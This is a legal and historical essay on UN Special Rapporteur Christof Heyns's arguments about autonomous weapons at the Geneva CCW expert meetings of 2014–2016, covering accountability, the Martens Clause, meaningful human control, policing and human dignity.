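# Christof Heyns's statements on autonomous weapons at the Geneva expert meetings, 2014–2016

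## Who Heyns was and how autonomous weapons reached the Geneva meetings

Christof Heyns was a South African human rights lawyer and a professor at the University of Pretoria. From 2010 to 2016 he was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. He addressed three expert meetings in Geneva on autonomous weapon systems, on 15 May 2014, 16 April 2015 and 14 April 2016. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention after a human activates them. The meetings took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties restrict or ban particular weapons. Heyns died on 28 March 2021. Conboy (2021), in *In Memoriam, Christof Heyns*, credited him with placing autonomous weapons on the international agenda. She was writing for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental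 groups that wants a ban.

### A mandate on killing

A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on one subject. The holder writes to governments about individual cases, visits countries that consent, and publishes findings, but cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Aptel, Probert and colleagues recount in *Christof at the UN* that Sri Lanka's government refused Heyns a visa during a dispute over footage of executions that its troops had allegedly carried out.

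Heyns's mandate covers unlawful killing in all circumstances. Arbitrary killing is unlawful in both peacetime and war, and states may not suspend the right to life even in an emergency, so a technology that changes who decides to kill bears directly on the mandate. His predecessor, Philip Alston, had already asked in 2010 for an expert group on robotic weapons and the law. Heyns began his own research in 2012 with roboticists, soldiers, philosophers and lawyers in Pretoria, and further consultations followed in New York and Florence. He later said he had learned most from the military people, according to the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014).

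Heyns drew on two bodies of law in everything he said about autonomous weapons. International human rights law protects individuals against abuse of power, in peace and in war. Under it, a police officer may kill only as a last resort, to protect life. International humanitarian law governs the conduct of armed conflict and is more permissive, allowing a soldier to kill an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In war, humanitarian law usually determines whether a killing was arbitrary, because it is the more specific law.

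### The report of April 2013

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics". He adopted a definition that the US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch both accepted: robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

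Heyns explained the limits of this definition in terms of a loop. A drone pilot who decides when to fire is in the loop, and someone who monitors an autonomous weapon and can override it is on the loop. But if the robot processes its data in nanoseconds and the supervisor has no practical access to the information it is acting on, Heyns wrote, the human is in fact out of the loop and the weapon counts as autonomous. He also distinguished automatic machines, such as household appliances, which work in a structured, predictable setting, from autonomous systems, which can function in an open one. An autonomous system's behaviour may therefore be unpredictable, especially when it meets other autonomous systems. By his account, no state had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, though some came close. Israel's Harpy, for instance, was built to find and destroy radar emitters after launch.

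In the report, Heyns conceded a good deal to supporters of the weapons. Robots react faster than humans and can keep operating when communications fail. They do not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and they do not rape. They can leave a digital trail, so their conduct might be easier to investigate than a soldier's. A frightened soldier facing an unidentified person may shoot at once, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. Heyns even allowed that there might be a duty to use machines if they could be made to follow humanitarian law better than people do, much as some human rights groups had argued for using "smart" bombs over less discriminating ones.

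He set several objections against this, some of which concerned the decision to use force at all. If a state risks no soldiers, its public may lose interest, and war may cease to be a last resort. Total deaths could then rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. He expected the weapons to attract states that practise targeted killing, and he worried about their use against demonstrators and other domestic opponents.

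Other objections concerned compliance with the law. A robot would have difficulty recognising that a soldier was surrendering, or distinguishing a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Proportionality depends on ideas such as good faith and the judgement of a reasonable commander, and nobody knew whether programmers could turn those into code. Yet Heyns thought that a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply.

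He therefore could not rest the case on technical failure. Instead, he asked whether anyone could properly answer for an unlawful killing by such a weapon, and whether it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if machines saved lives on average. Better engineering could meet many of the report's objections, but he called the second question an overriding consideration, because if the practice is wrong in itself, no level of technical competence can justify it.

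Heyns relied partly on the Martens Clause for legal support. Under this provision, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. He wrote that the clause prohibits weapons that run counter to public conscience. This is a strong reading, because the clause does not mention any weapon or include a test for what public conscience requires, and lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon unlawful on its own.

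Heyns recommended a more cautious step than a ban: each state should declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until states agreed on an international framework. He also recommended that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights convene a panel of specialists, in fields from robotics and military operations to ethics, to report within a year. He urged haste because regulators know little about a technology before it exists, and afterwards face vested interests that want to keep it. He put the burden of proof on those who wished to deploy the weapons. He also praised the United States for a 2012 directive that barred developing or fielding the weapons unless officials followed certain procedures, and described the directive as a form of moratorium.

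### The Council debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. He told the Council that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons*. In the debate that followed, governments discussed the subject in a multilateral forum for the first time. Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published transcripts of the debate in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013).

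No state opposed further discussion, but they disagreed about what to do. Sierra Leone and Cuba backed the moratorium. Pakistan wanted to go further and ban the weapons, arguing that experience with drones showed how hard it is to restrict a technology once armies are using it. The United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient and said it would not support a ban. The US delegate observed that some weapons already in service met the report's basic definition, such as the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, which can run in a supervised autonomous mode. This was awkward for Heyns because a moratorium on use, read literally, might have covered defensive systems that the United States had operated for decades.

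States also disagreed over where the discussion belonged. France's delegate proposed the CCW, saying it brought together the necessary legal, technical and military expertise, and questioned the need for a panel under the High Commissioner. Brazil's delegate suggested the CCW for any future rules but also supported the panel and wanted the Council to keep examining the matter from its own perspective. The European Union, Britain and the United States all wanted the main discussion outside the Council, without naming the CCW. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, later listed Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States as having called for the CCW. In her own transcripts, only Brazil and France did so. Pakistan cited a CCW protocol as a precedent for a ban, and Switzerland supported Heyns's panel.

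In the Human Rights Council, discussion would have started from the right to life, which covers policing as well as war. The CCW deals with weapons under humanitarian law, so Heyns would have to argue there that human rights were relevant. He wanted the Council to stay involved too. In April 2014, a month before the first Geneva meeting, Heyns (2014) called on it to do so in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*.

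### What the CCW could do

The CCW, which dates from 1980, consists of a framework convention and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or its remnants. Its parties can add more protocols. Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, bans blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet used on the battlefield. Michael Møller, the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, cited this as the example to follow when he opened the first meeting on autonomous weapons, in an address published as UN Geneva's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014). The comparison is limited because a blinding laser has one recognisable purpose, while Heyns himself had noted that autonomous weapons combine many technologies, often with civilian uses, and would be harder to restrict.

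CCW parties decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a proposal. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, thought this clearly mattered to governments, because the UN General Assembly decides by majority. She had pressed states to move the discussion from the Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, and sixteen of them spoke there in October 2013 in favour of using the CCW. Kane connects the move with Heyns's separate report on armed drones, but the possibility had already come up in the Council debate in May.

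On 11 November 2013, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who chaired the CCW's annual meeting that year, proposed a three-day meeting of experts. Four days later the parties adopted the proposal but extended the meeting to four days, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) records. The mandate only called for participants to discuss questions about "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and for the chair to report on the discussion under his own responsibility.

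An informal meeting of experts therefore could not negotiate a protocol, and the chair's report was not binding. The parties would decide at their next annual meeting whether to continue. The 2015 mandate kept these terms and allowed up to five days, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In 2016 the participants could also agree, by consensus, on recommendations to the CCW's review conference that December.

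Heyns attended these meetings as an invited speaker, with no vote. Experts opened each session with short presentations, and delegates then responded. Aptel and colleagues describe him as a representative from the Human Rights Council, but the CCW (2014) agenda lists him only as a professor at the University of Pretoria, with "Human rights law issues" as his topic.

### Meaningful human control

By the first meeting, much of the discussion had come to focus on "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not occur in the 2013 report. Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, brought the phrase into the debate. It means that a human must have real control over each use of force, and that pressing a button without understanding what will follow is not enough. Boillot (2014) explained in *Remarks on autonomous weapons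 systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* that the group thought it necessary to say so because the law on the use of force assumes human control over weapons but nowhere explicitly requires it.

Heyns took up the phrase quickly. In an e-mail to the Arms Control Association on 21 May 2014, six days after his first statement, he wrote of control over "each attack" and said the concept needed further development. The following month he called it perhaps the most promising line of thinking, but admitted that he and others were still working out what it would mean in practice. Open questions included how much a commander must know and how long a weapon may operate before someone has to decide again.

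### The surviving record

The UN in Geneva posted texts and a transcript of Heyns's statements and made audio recordings. The chairs' reports and the notes of groups campaigning for a ban paraphrase or summarise what he said. For 2014, Wareham's report and Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) paraphrase the discussion, and the May e-mail and June interview preserve his own words from the weeks afterwards. For 2015, Article 36's *Statement to session on 'way ahead'* (2015), made the next day, briefly refers to his dignity argument, and UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015) includes a chair's summary. For 2016, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 5* summarises his statement, and Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016) draws on both posted statements and notes. Campaigners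 had an interest in what they chose to write down, so their paraphrases are weaker evidence of his exact position than a text or recording. Even a posted text can differ from the speech. In the 2013 Council debate, Cuba's delegate endorsed the moratorium aloud, but its written statement did not mention it.

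## May 2014: human rights law and the question of who answers for a killing

Heyns first addressed the CCW on the morning of 15 May 2014, in a session on law other than humanitarian law. Thilo Marauhn of the University of Giessen spoke before him on responsibility, and Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy spoke after him on when states may resort to force. The day before, Melzer and two other lawyers had told delegates that existing law could govern the weapons. Heyns disagreed and argued that new legal concepts would be necessary, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*.

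Heyns spoke in a personal capacity, not as Special Rapporteur, according to Wareham. The CCW agenda is consistent with this, as it lists only his university post. *Meaningful deliberation*, a daily report from the meeting (Acheson, 2014), calls him the Special Rapporteur, but probably just to identify him. His remarks therefore had no formal backing from the Human Rights Council.

### The statement of 15 May

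According to Wareham, Heyns said the weapons raised "very profound legal and moral questions". He urged delegates not to ignore human rights law, which applies at all times and complements humanitarian law. Mexico's delegate took up the point, warning that states could use the weapons outside armed conflict. The US delegate replied that humanitarian law was the relevant framework because it governs states' legal reviews of new weapons.

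Heyns was also concerned about a "great degree of unpredictability" in truly autonomous weapons. Earlier that morning, Israel's delegate had argued that such systems might follow the law better than soldiers because they would be more predictable and have no emotions. But the two positions overlap. Heyns had explained in March that computers do not act at random. He thought autonomous weapons were unpredictable because nobody can foresee every interaction between a system and a complex environment. Israel's delegate proposed to deal with complexity by limiting a system to a certain territory, task or type of target, and Heyns had also recommended limits of that kind.

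Heyns considered the precautionary principle from environmental law relevant because of the unpredictability. It allows regulators to act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. He also invoked the Martens Clause and called meaningful human control a "useful starting concept" for that stage of the debate. He said it was "equally important" to discuss the weapons in the Human Rights Council. He asked states to be more open about the weapons they develop and use, and he wanted more women and people from the Global South in the discussions. Heyns was the only one of the experts Wareham lists who came from an African institution.

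### Who could be held responsible

Heyns had set out his full argument about accountability seven weeks earlier, in a talk at a meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held in Geneva from 26 to 28 March. The meeting brought together 13 independent experts and officials from 21 states. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) includes his own summary of the talk.

Heyns began by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the weapons were lawful in some circumstances. If every use were illegal, anyone who used one would be answerable simply for using it. It is harder to say who is answerable when a lawful weapon shoots someone who has surrendered or kills far too many civilians. The law normally holds people to account for decisions they controlled, but here no human decided to fire, and punishing the machine would make no sense.

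Heyns considered accountability part of the rights to life and dignity. In his view, a state that cannot hold anyone accountable for an unlawful killing leaves those rights unprotected. He wrote that if autonomous weapons necessarily created such a vacuum in accountability, that would be a further reason to regard them as illegal.

People still design, buy and activate autonomous weapons. Heyns called this the "wider loop" and accepted that there would always be a human in it. He accepted that anyone in it who acted with malice, for instance by programming a machine to cause a disaster, could be held accountable. His doubts about accountability concerned what he called "normal, authorized usage", and he considered in turn each party that might be held responsible.

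Convicting the commander or operator, the most obvious people to hold responsible, would require *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Heyns doubted that a court could expect a commander to "foresee the unforeseeable" while using the weapon within its approved limits. The commander would say that others had authorised the system and that he had relied on their knowledge of the risks. The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors answer for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, but it covers the acts of human subordinates.

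Each programmer usually writes one part of a system, and the same code may have civilian uses. The manufacturer sees more of the system. Heyns thought product liability, and even corporate criminal responsibility, might apply to manufacturers in some cases, but courts had hardly tested either in this field.

A state is responsible under international law for wrongful acts attributable to it, and may have to pay compensation. This responsibility is not criminal, and Heyns noted that states had not often been held to account for breaches of humanitarian law. Still, he thought state responsibility could become important, since states choose which weapons to acquire and have a duty to review them. Marco Sassòli, a Geneva law professor at the same meeting, made a similar distinction. He thought that a state that uses a weapon programmed in peacetime to disregard humanitarian law has failed to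 take the required precautions, but that criminal responsibility for it is "trickier".

Heyns did not think that holding a state or company responsible could fully replace holding a person responsible, because some purposes of punishment, such as retribution, may not carry over. He also did not want to spread responsibility across everyone involved: "If everyone is responsible, no one is responsible." By contrast, Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth argued at the same meeting that if a machine replaced a drone crew, the crew's moral responsibility would be added to that of every officer and minister above them. However, Lee was speaking of moral responsibility, and a prosecutor still has to prove a charge against a particular person.

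### An invented case

An invented case illustrates the difficulty. An army has approved an armed drone that searches open country for military lorries and attacks them without a person authorising each attack. At six in the morning, a commander launches it over a valley after her intelligence officers tell her that all the civilians have left. Just before noon, a dam fails upstream, and families from the next valley escape along the road in old army lorries. The drone is working as designed when it matches the lorries to its target profile and kills fourteen people.

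Investigators could easily establish the facts, because the drone's log would record every step. But a prosecutor would find it hard to charge anyone. The commander did not know about the families or intend to kill them, the programmers' code worked as specified, and the manufacturer delivered what the army had ordered. The state could still pay the survivors.

Marauhn's talk at the CCW offers one approach to the case. According to Wareham, Marauhn regarded responsibility as mainly a matter of command and control, with "the launching of the attack" as the decisive moment. On his view, the programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would still be subject to the law. The investigators would therefore ask what the commander knew at six o'clock. If she knew the road was an evacuation route, she would have to answer for the launch, however many hours passed before the drone fired.

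Sassòli's March paper partly supports Marauhn. Sassòli argued that the people who plan an attack may be far from it in time and place, provided they define the limits within which the robot attacks and give it the information it needs. But he thought a machine could not judge proportionality alone for long, because the military advantage of hitting a target changes with the commander's plans, so someone would have to keep updating the machine. By that standard, sending the drone out for six hours without updates may itself have been a failure to take precautions.

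The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts, answered Marauhn in the same session. David Akerson, speaking for ICRAC (2014), agreed that launch could be a point for establishing accountability. But he argued that with an autonomous weapon, further decisions follow the last human one. Humans cannot anticipate the conditions the system will meet, he said, or predict its behaviour, even if it follows its program perfectly. He asked whether control and responsibility were not gradually passing from people to machines.

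His colleague Heather Roff, speaking for ICRAC (2014), had raised the problem of command responsibility. She said it requires that a commander have effective control over subordinates, know or have reason to know of their crimes, and fail to prevent or punish them. These conditions link a commander to people, not to weapons, and nobody can punish a drone. Roff also argued that effective control over a system that learns is impossible. This goes too far as a claim about all autonomous weapons, since many need not learn after launch, but the doctrine still fails for the drone in the invented case, which does not learn.

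Marauhn's rule identifies a person and a moment, but it does not establish a guilty mind. A court would still have to decide what the commander could foresee, and she can foresee less the longer the drone flies and the larger the area it covers. If she had launched it for twenty minutes over a stretch of road she was watching, few people would doubt that she was responsible for the attack. Marauhn's reply therefore works well for short, confined missions but poorly for long missions over large areas.

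Another objection is that wars already include deaths for which nobody is guilty. Australia's delegate asked how command responsibility worked when an existing guided weapon behaved unexpectedly and missed its target. If such a weapon kills a family, the deaths may be an accident rather than a crime, and few lawyers would call the weapon illegal for that reason. Heyns therefore needs to show that autonomous weapons would cause such deaths in ordinary use, not only through rare faults. His point about complex environments makes this plausible, but in 2014 he had no record of their use to prove it.

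Legislators could also change the criminal law, for example to punish commanders who recklessly launch a weapon they do not understand. That would cover some cases, but not a careful commander who is surprised by what happens. Heyns had also warned that the gap might persist in practice even if the law assigned responsibility, because judges may sympathise with a defendant who can say "the machine did it".

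Human Rights Watch developed the argument more fully in *Mind the Gap* (2015), which also describes obstacles to civil claims, including the immunity of military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law. The formal CCW group that took over from the expert meetings later affirmed accountability as a guiding principle. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, notes a lack of progress since then and argues for a mechanism to impute accountability. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) takes up whether individuals can be criminally liable for what the weapons do, a question lawyers had still not settled.

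### The remedies Heyns proposed

In the conclusion of his March paper, Heyns wrote, "Accountability follows control." On this reasoning, nobody can answer for a decision that nobody controlled, so he wanted all states to have a positive duty to ensure meaningful human control over each attack or use of force. He also asked for international guidelines on what such control meant and how to enforce it. He argued that using the weapons without clear accountability would be unlawful.

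Heyns expected states to dispute the meaning of the phrase. He also expected a grey area of weapons just short of full autonomy, even if states banned fully autonomous ones. For the weapons in this grey area, he relied on the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. He suggested that reviewers could restrict the time and area in which a system operates, and that states could train and license operators and regulate trade in the systems. He also suggested an equivalent domestic review for systems that police might use.

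In the invented case, a time limit would have done more than any change to criminal law. If the drone had been required to return after an hour, the commander would have had to decide again and might have learned about the dam. But review is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the March meeting, pointed out that only a handful of countries had formal review processes.

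Heyns also thought the law required the weapons to perform at least marginally better than humans, since attackers must minimise civilian casualties. In practice he expected a much higher standard, like the one courts apply to medical specialists, because the public would be outraged when machines killed civilians. He warned of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer even on questions of value. He also warned that states would use the weapons outside their approved limits, as he believed they had done with drones when they applied the looser targeting rules of war far from any armed conflict.

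Heyns ended by discussing the experts' own role. He said that if international bodies approved the weapons without qualification, states could later say that the world's humanitarian and human rights watchdogs had considered the matter and found no problem.

### Whether the Martens Clause forbids anything

Heyns told the CCW meeting that autonomous weapons were the "exact kind of situation that the Martens Clause is designed to address". Versions of the clause appear in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and both Additional Protocols of 1977, according to a blog post published by the ICRC (2017). Heyns had called the clause a "longstanding and binding rule" in his 2013 report, which the ICRC reproduces in part. He cited it there alongside a provision of the 1907 Hague Convention that requires a person to command any combatant.

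Several speakers had already rejected that reading on 14 May, according to Wareham. Melzer said the clause was not a binding rule, and that public conscience was a valid ethical consideration but had no legal force. Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had served in the George W. Bush administration, said the clause imposed no additional requirements. The US delegate said it did not prohibit any weapon and only restated that customary principles apply where no specific rule exists. The delegate argued that if public opinion could make a weapon illegal, the law would change whenever opinion did, and that people often denounce new weapons.

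The ICRC's delegate replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause to be an effective means of addressing rapid changes in technology and part of customary international law. This answers Melzer's objection better than it answers the American one, because a clause can bind states without settling what it forbids, and the court did not say in that remark that the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. India's delegate called the clause an important reference point but said it might not be an adequate filter for new weapons.

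When Heyns said in May that the Martens Clause was made for such a situation, he may have meant only that the law has a gap and that humanity and public conscience should guide whoever fills it. Asaro had argued along these lines in March, treating the clause as a source for new law, though he added that whether most people object to being killed by a machine is an empirical question. Human Rights Watch later went further and argued that fully autonomous weapons would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

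### What "meaningful" control might require

Heyns believed a consensus was emerging on meaningful human control. Most delegations that spoke favoured it in some form, but several had reservations. Acheson reports in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity* that, on the last day, India's delegate called the concept vague and the US delegate said it did not capture the full range of human activity in developing, acquiring and using the weapons. Pakistan's delegate feared it would be a weak substitute for a ban. Waxman had warned it could call many existing systems into question.

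Neither Heyns's March paper nor the notes of his May statement contain a definition, but the paper implies that someone must control each attack, not only the decision to deploy a system. It also implies that the operator needs training and that the system needs limits in time and space. Acheson reports that the campaign group Article 36 put more weight on information, saying that those responsible must know about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's physical effects. Article 36 and Asaro also wanted a person to have enough room to deliberate morally before an attack.

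These conditions can conflict with the military reasons for autonomy. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told the meeting that armed forces wanted humans out of the loop mainly because of speed and lost communications. A commander cannot deliberate over each attack by a weapon that is out of contact. Time limits could help by making the weapon return, but requiring a new human decision before every strike would exclude some missions armed forces might want the weapons for.

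### Geneva's other forum

The Human Rights Council met in Geneva from 10 to 27 June 2014, within a month of the CCW meeting. Heyns presented his April report on 12 June. It dealt mainly with police use of lethal force, as Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014) explains, and had much less on autonomous weapons than the 2013 report. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) noted that Heyns had made four recommendations on the weapons in the earlier report, while in the new one he recommended that the Council "engage with the work done by the disarmament structures".

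This request was modest and left the main discussion with the CCW. At the May meeting, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand had also supported further work both in the CCW and in other relevant forums. The American argument that humanitarian law was the relevant framework, however, left the Council little to add.

Campaigners supported Heyns. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom hosted a briefing during the session to report on the CCW discussion and explain why the weapons belonged on the human rights agenda, according to Reaching Critical Will's *June/July 2014 E-News* (2014). On 13 June the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) went further than Heyns in its request to the Council, calling for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

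The case for involving the Council rested largely on the possible use of autonomous weapons in policing. WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014) noted that much of the debate since Heyns's first report had been about armed conflict. Human Rights Watch (2015) told the next CCW expert meeting, in April 2015, that the weapons were perhaps even more likely to violate human rights law than humanitarian law, and that the Council should also keep them on its agenda.

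## April 2015: human dignity and the use of force by police

Part of Heyns's October 2014 report to the UN General Assembly dealt with unmanned weapons for police forces and private security firms. Desert Wolf, a South African company, was producing a crowd-control drone called the Skunk Riot Control Copter. A US firm was developing a drone that fires an 80,000-volt dart at intruders and fleeing suspects. A German company had built a system that released tear gas automatically if someone ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. By the distinction Heyns had drawn in 2013, the tear gas system was automatic, not autonomous, but it could already use force on a person without an officer deciding to.

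### Police weapons and the word "lethal"

The rules for police are stricter because a state has a different relationship with the people it protects than with its enemies in war. A soldier may attack any enemy fighter, but a police officer has to judge the particular person and circumstances. If a man is holding a knife, the officer must consider whether he means to use it and whether there is a way to stop him without killing him. Any force, even force unlikely to kill, must be the minimum the situation requires.

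Heyns doubted that a machine could understand human intentions well enough to make this judgement. He also pointed out that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone, which removes the main alternative to force. In *A drone is not a cop*, a 2014 University of Pretoria press release, he added that a remotely controlled drone can hardly assist people who need help, which is also part of police work. He also thought the machines could degrade people without killing them. He wrote that if a government sent unmanned weapons, even less lethal ones, against striking mineworkers, many would see it as "less than human treatment".

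Heyns came to object to the word "lethal" because police often use tear gas, rubber bullets or electric shocks to avoid killing, so a discussion of lethal weapons leaves out much of what they might automate. He had used the word himself in 2013, and the CCW had it in the title of its meetings. In a footnote to the October report he wrote that it "unduly restricts the discussion". He had already suggested at a side event organised by WILPF that the debate should cover weapons ranging from lethal ones in war to less lethal ones outside it. According to Wareham, he returned to the issue in Geneva on 16 April 2015 and asked whether "lethal" was necessary at all.

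The United States accepted part of the argument that day. The U.S. Delegation (2015) said that human rights law and national law would play a vital role in any discussion of using the weapons for law enforcement, border control or crowd control. A year earlier, its delegate had called humanitarian law the relevant framework. Ireland's delegate went further, saying that human rights forums also needed to address the weapons. A later legal study, the Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, supports Heyns on this point, arguing that humanitarian law would never be the only law that applies to autonomous weapons and often would not be the main one.

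### The statement of 16 April

The second expert meeting ran from 13 to 17 April 2015, with Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany as chair. Heyns spoke on the Thursday morning, in a session on human rights and ethics. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists him as Special Rapporteur this time. The other panellists were Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, the philosopher Patrick Lin, and Karolina Zawieska, who spoke about the habit of describing machines in human terms.

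Heyns's own text of his statement is in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter on the work of Alston and Heyns as Special Rapporteurs. In the text, he mentions that 276 Nigerian girls had disappeared a year before that week, which places it in mid-April 2015. He may not have followed the text exactly when he spoke.

Heyns organized the statement around two questions about autonomous weapons. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether the weapons can hit only lawful targets and keep harm to civilians within the limits of humanitarian law. If they cannot, using them violates the right to life of the civilians they kill. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether a machine that can meet these requirements should select people for killing, even when the law allows soldiers to kill them.

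Heyns proposed that states accept autonomous weapons only as "good tools". In his view, a weapon is a tool if people use it for their own purposes and keep meaningful control over it, and a good one if it targets at least as accurately as people do. He thought there was a case for demanding greater accuracy. In his example from policing, several snipers surround a group of hostage-takers, and the hostages will survive only if all the snipers fire at once. A computer links the rifles and releases the shots when every sniper has a clear line of fire. Heyns considered this use legitimate because people choose the targets and decide to shoot, leaving only the timing to the computer.

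Heyns saw much less room for autonomy in policing than in war. Police officers have a duty to protect the public and usually need to be present to do it. With a remotely controlled weapon the officer is physically absent, and with a fully autonomous one the officer is also "psychologically absent" from the decision to use force.

Heyns ended by calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, those without meaningful human control. In 2013 he had asked only for a moratorium, which he told the delegates was partly to give them and himself time to decide.

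### What is wrong with killing a lawful target by machine

The argument from dignity concerns an enemy fighter whom humanitarian law allows a soldier to kill, but who still has other rights. Heyns compared him to a prisoner lawfully sentenced to death, whom the state still may not behead. If how someone is lawfully killed can wrong them, the law's permission to kill the fighter does not settle how an army may do it.

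Heyns objected to what he called "death by algorithm". A fully autonomous weapon fires when data from its sensors match a description of a target, and no human considers whether the person targeted has to die. Heyns argued that this treats the person as an object to be destroyed, or in his phrase as zeros and ones.

Two years later, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns explained more exactly what is missing. An attack in war must be lawful, and a human being must also think it necessary and warranted in the particular case. The law permits a soldier to shoot but seldom requires it. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, could have qualified for a medal by shooting down a damaged Allied bomber, but he escorted it to safety. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired on the bomber. Heyns admitted that most people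 under attack in a modern war have no real chance of mercy, but he thought it mattered that the chance had never disappeared completely.

He also objected to deciding in advance whom to kill. Lawyers widely regard a mandatory death penalty as a violation of the right to life, because the legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria and the judge cannot consider the individual. Heyns thought that someone who writes a targeting program does much the same, deciding to kill people who fit a description without knowing the circumstances in which they will die.

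The argument applies even if the machine makes no mistakes, because a weapon that hit only enemy fighters would still kill them without a human deciding each case.

### Lin's doubts

Lin spoke on the same panel and was unconvinced. In his testimony, *The right to life and the Martens Clause* (Lin, 2015), he called dignity a vague concept and asked whether respect for the enemy was a real requirement or "just a romantic notion". He argued that few soldiers think about the moral worth of the person they are shooting at, and that some act out of hatred or racism. He acknowledged that a soldier is at least capable of respect and a machine is not, but he drew the opposite conclusion from Heyns. He thought it made little sense to hold machines to a standard based on a capacity they lack, since nobody expects a bullet, a guided missile or a dog to respect its target. He also asked why it should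 be undignified for a machine to shoot someone cleanly when it is not undignified for a person to blow him apart.

Heyns was asking for a person to make the decision, not for the machine to show respect. The comparison with bullets misses this point, because the person who fires a bullet has already selected the target.

Lin made a better argument that, if killing requires moral reflection, the reflection could perhaps take place when people design and deploy the weapon, or when political leaders authorise its use. Heyns's reply is that these people decide too early and know too little. Yet in the 2017 article he accepted that deliberation need not precede every release of force, provided it takes place somewhere in the process that leads to an attack.

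That concession makes the line hard to draw. Suppose the lorries in the invented drone case had carried enemy soldiers. The commander decided at six in the morning to attack any military lorry in the valley, and nobody thought about these particular soldiers before the drone killed them at noon. But an artillery officer who shells a supply road at night does not think about particular soldiers either. Heyns could say that the officer fires immediately at a road he has chosen, while the commander's order stayed in force for six hours before the drone attacked. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and he describes the loss of dignity as a difference in kind. He was aware of the difficulty. In 2015 he discussed a weapon confined to an area without civilians and said that the operator's choice of area might be "part of the answer", along with the time between activation and firing,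 but he did not say how long that time could be.

### A moral claim or a legal one

Heyns intended the argument to be both legal and moral. Part of the legal claim rests on the right to life, which forbids arbitrary killing. Asaro had argued that humanitarian law implicitly requires a human to deliberate before using lethal force. If Asaro is right, a killing without such deliberation is arbitrary even when the victim is a lawful target. In April 2015 Heyns said only that some people held this view and that it needed more work, but by 2017 he was defending it himself.

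The other legal basis is a right to dignity, which, as he acknowledged, the treaties treat differently. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises the right. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity only in passing, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not recognise it as a right, but the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights explicitly does. The African Commission, which monitors the Charter, describes the right to life as protecting a "dignified life", and it said in a 2015 general comment that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. The legal claim is therefore firmest in Africa. However, a general comment is an interpretation, and the Charter does not bind the United States or the other states outside Africa that develop the weapons. African lawyers have continued this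 line of work. In *Examining the jus ad bellum*, Chengeta and Manyatera (2026) approach the governance of the weapons from what they call African freedom values.

Several governments doubted that there was any legal claim. Wareham reports that on 15 April Greece's delegate asked what legal basis a ban would have if the weapons could fully comply with humanitarian law. Greece was uncomfortable with leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, but its delegate could think only of the Martens Clause as a legal basis and doubted that it would be enough. Russia's delegate called the clause part of customary law and a significant barrier to the weapons.

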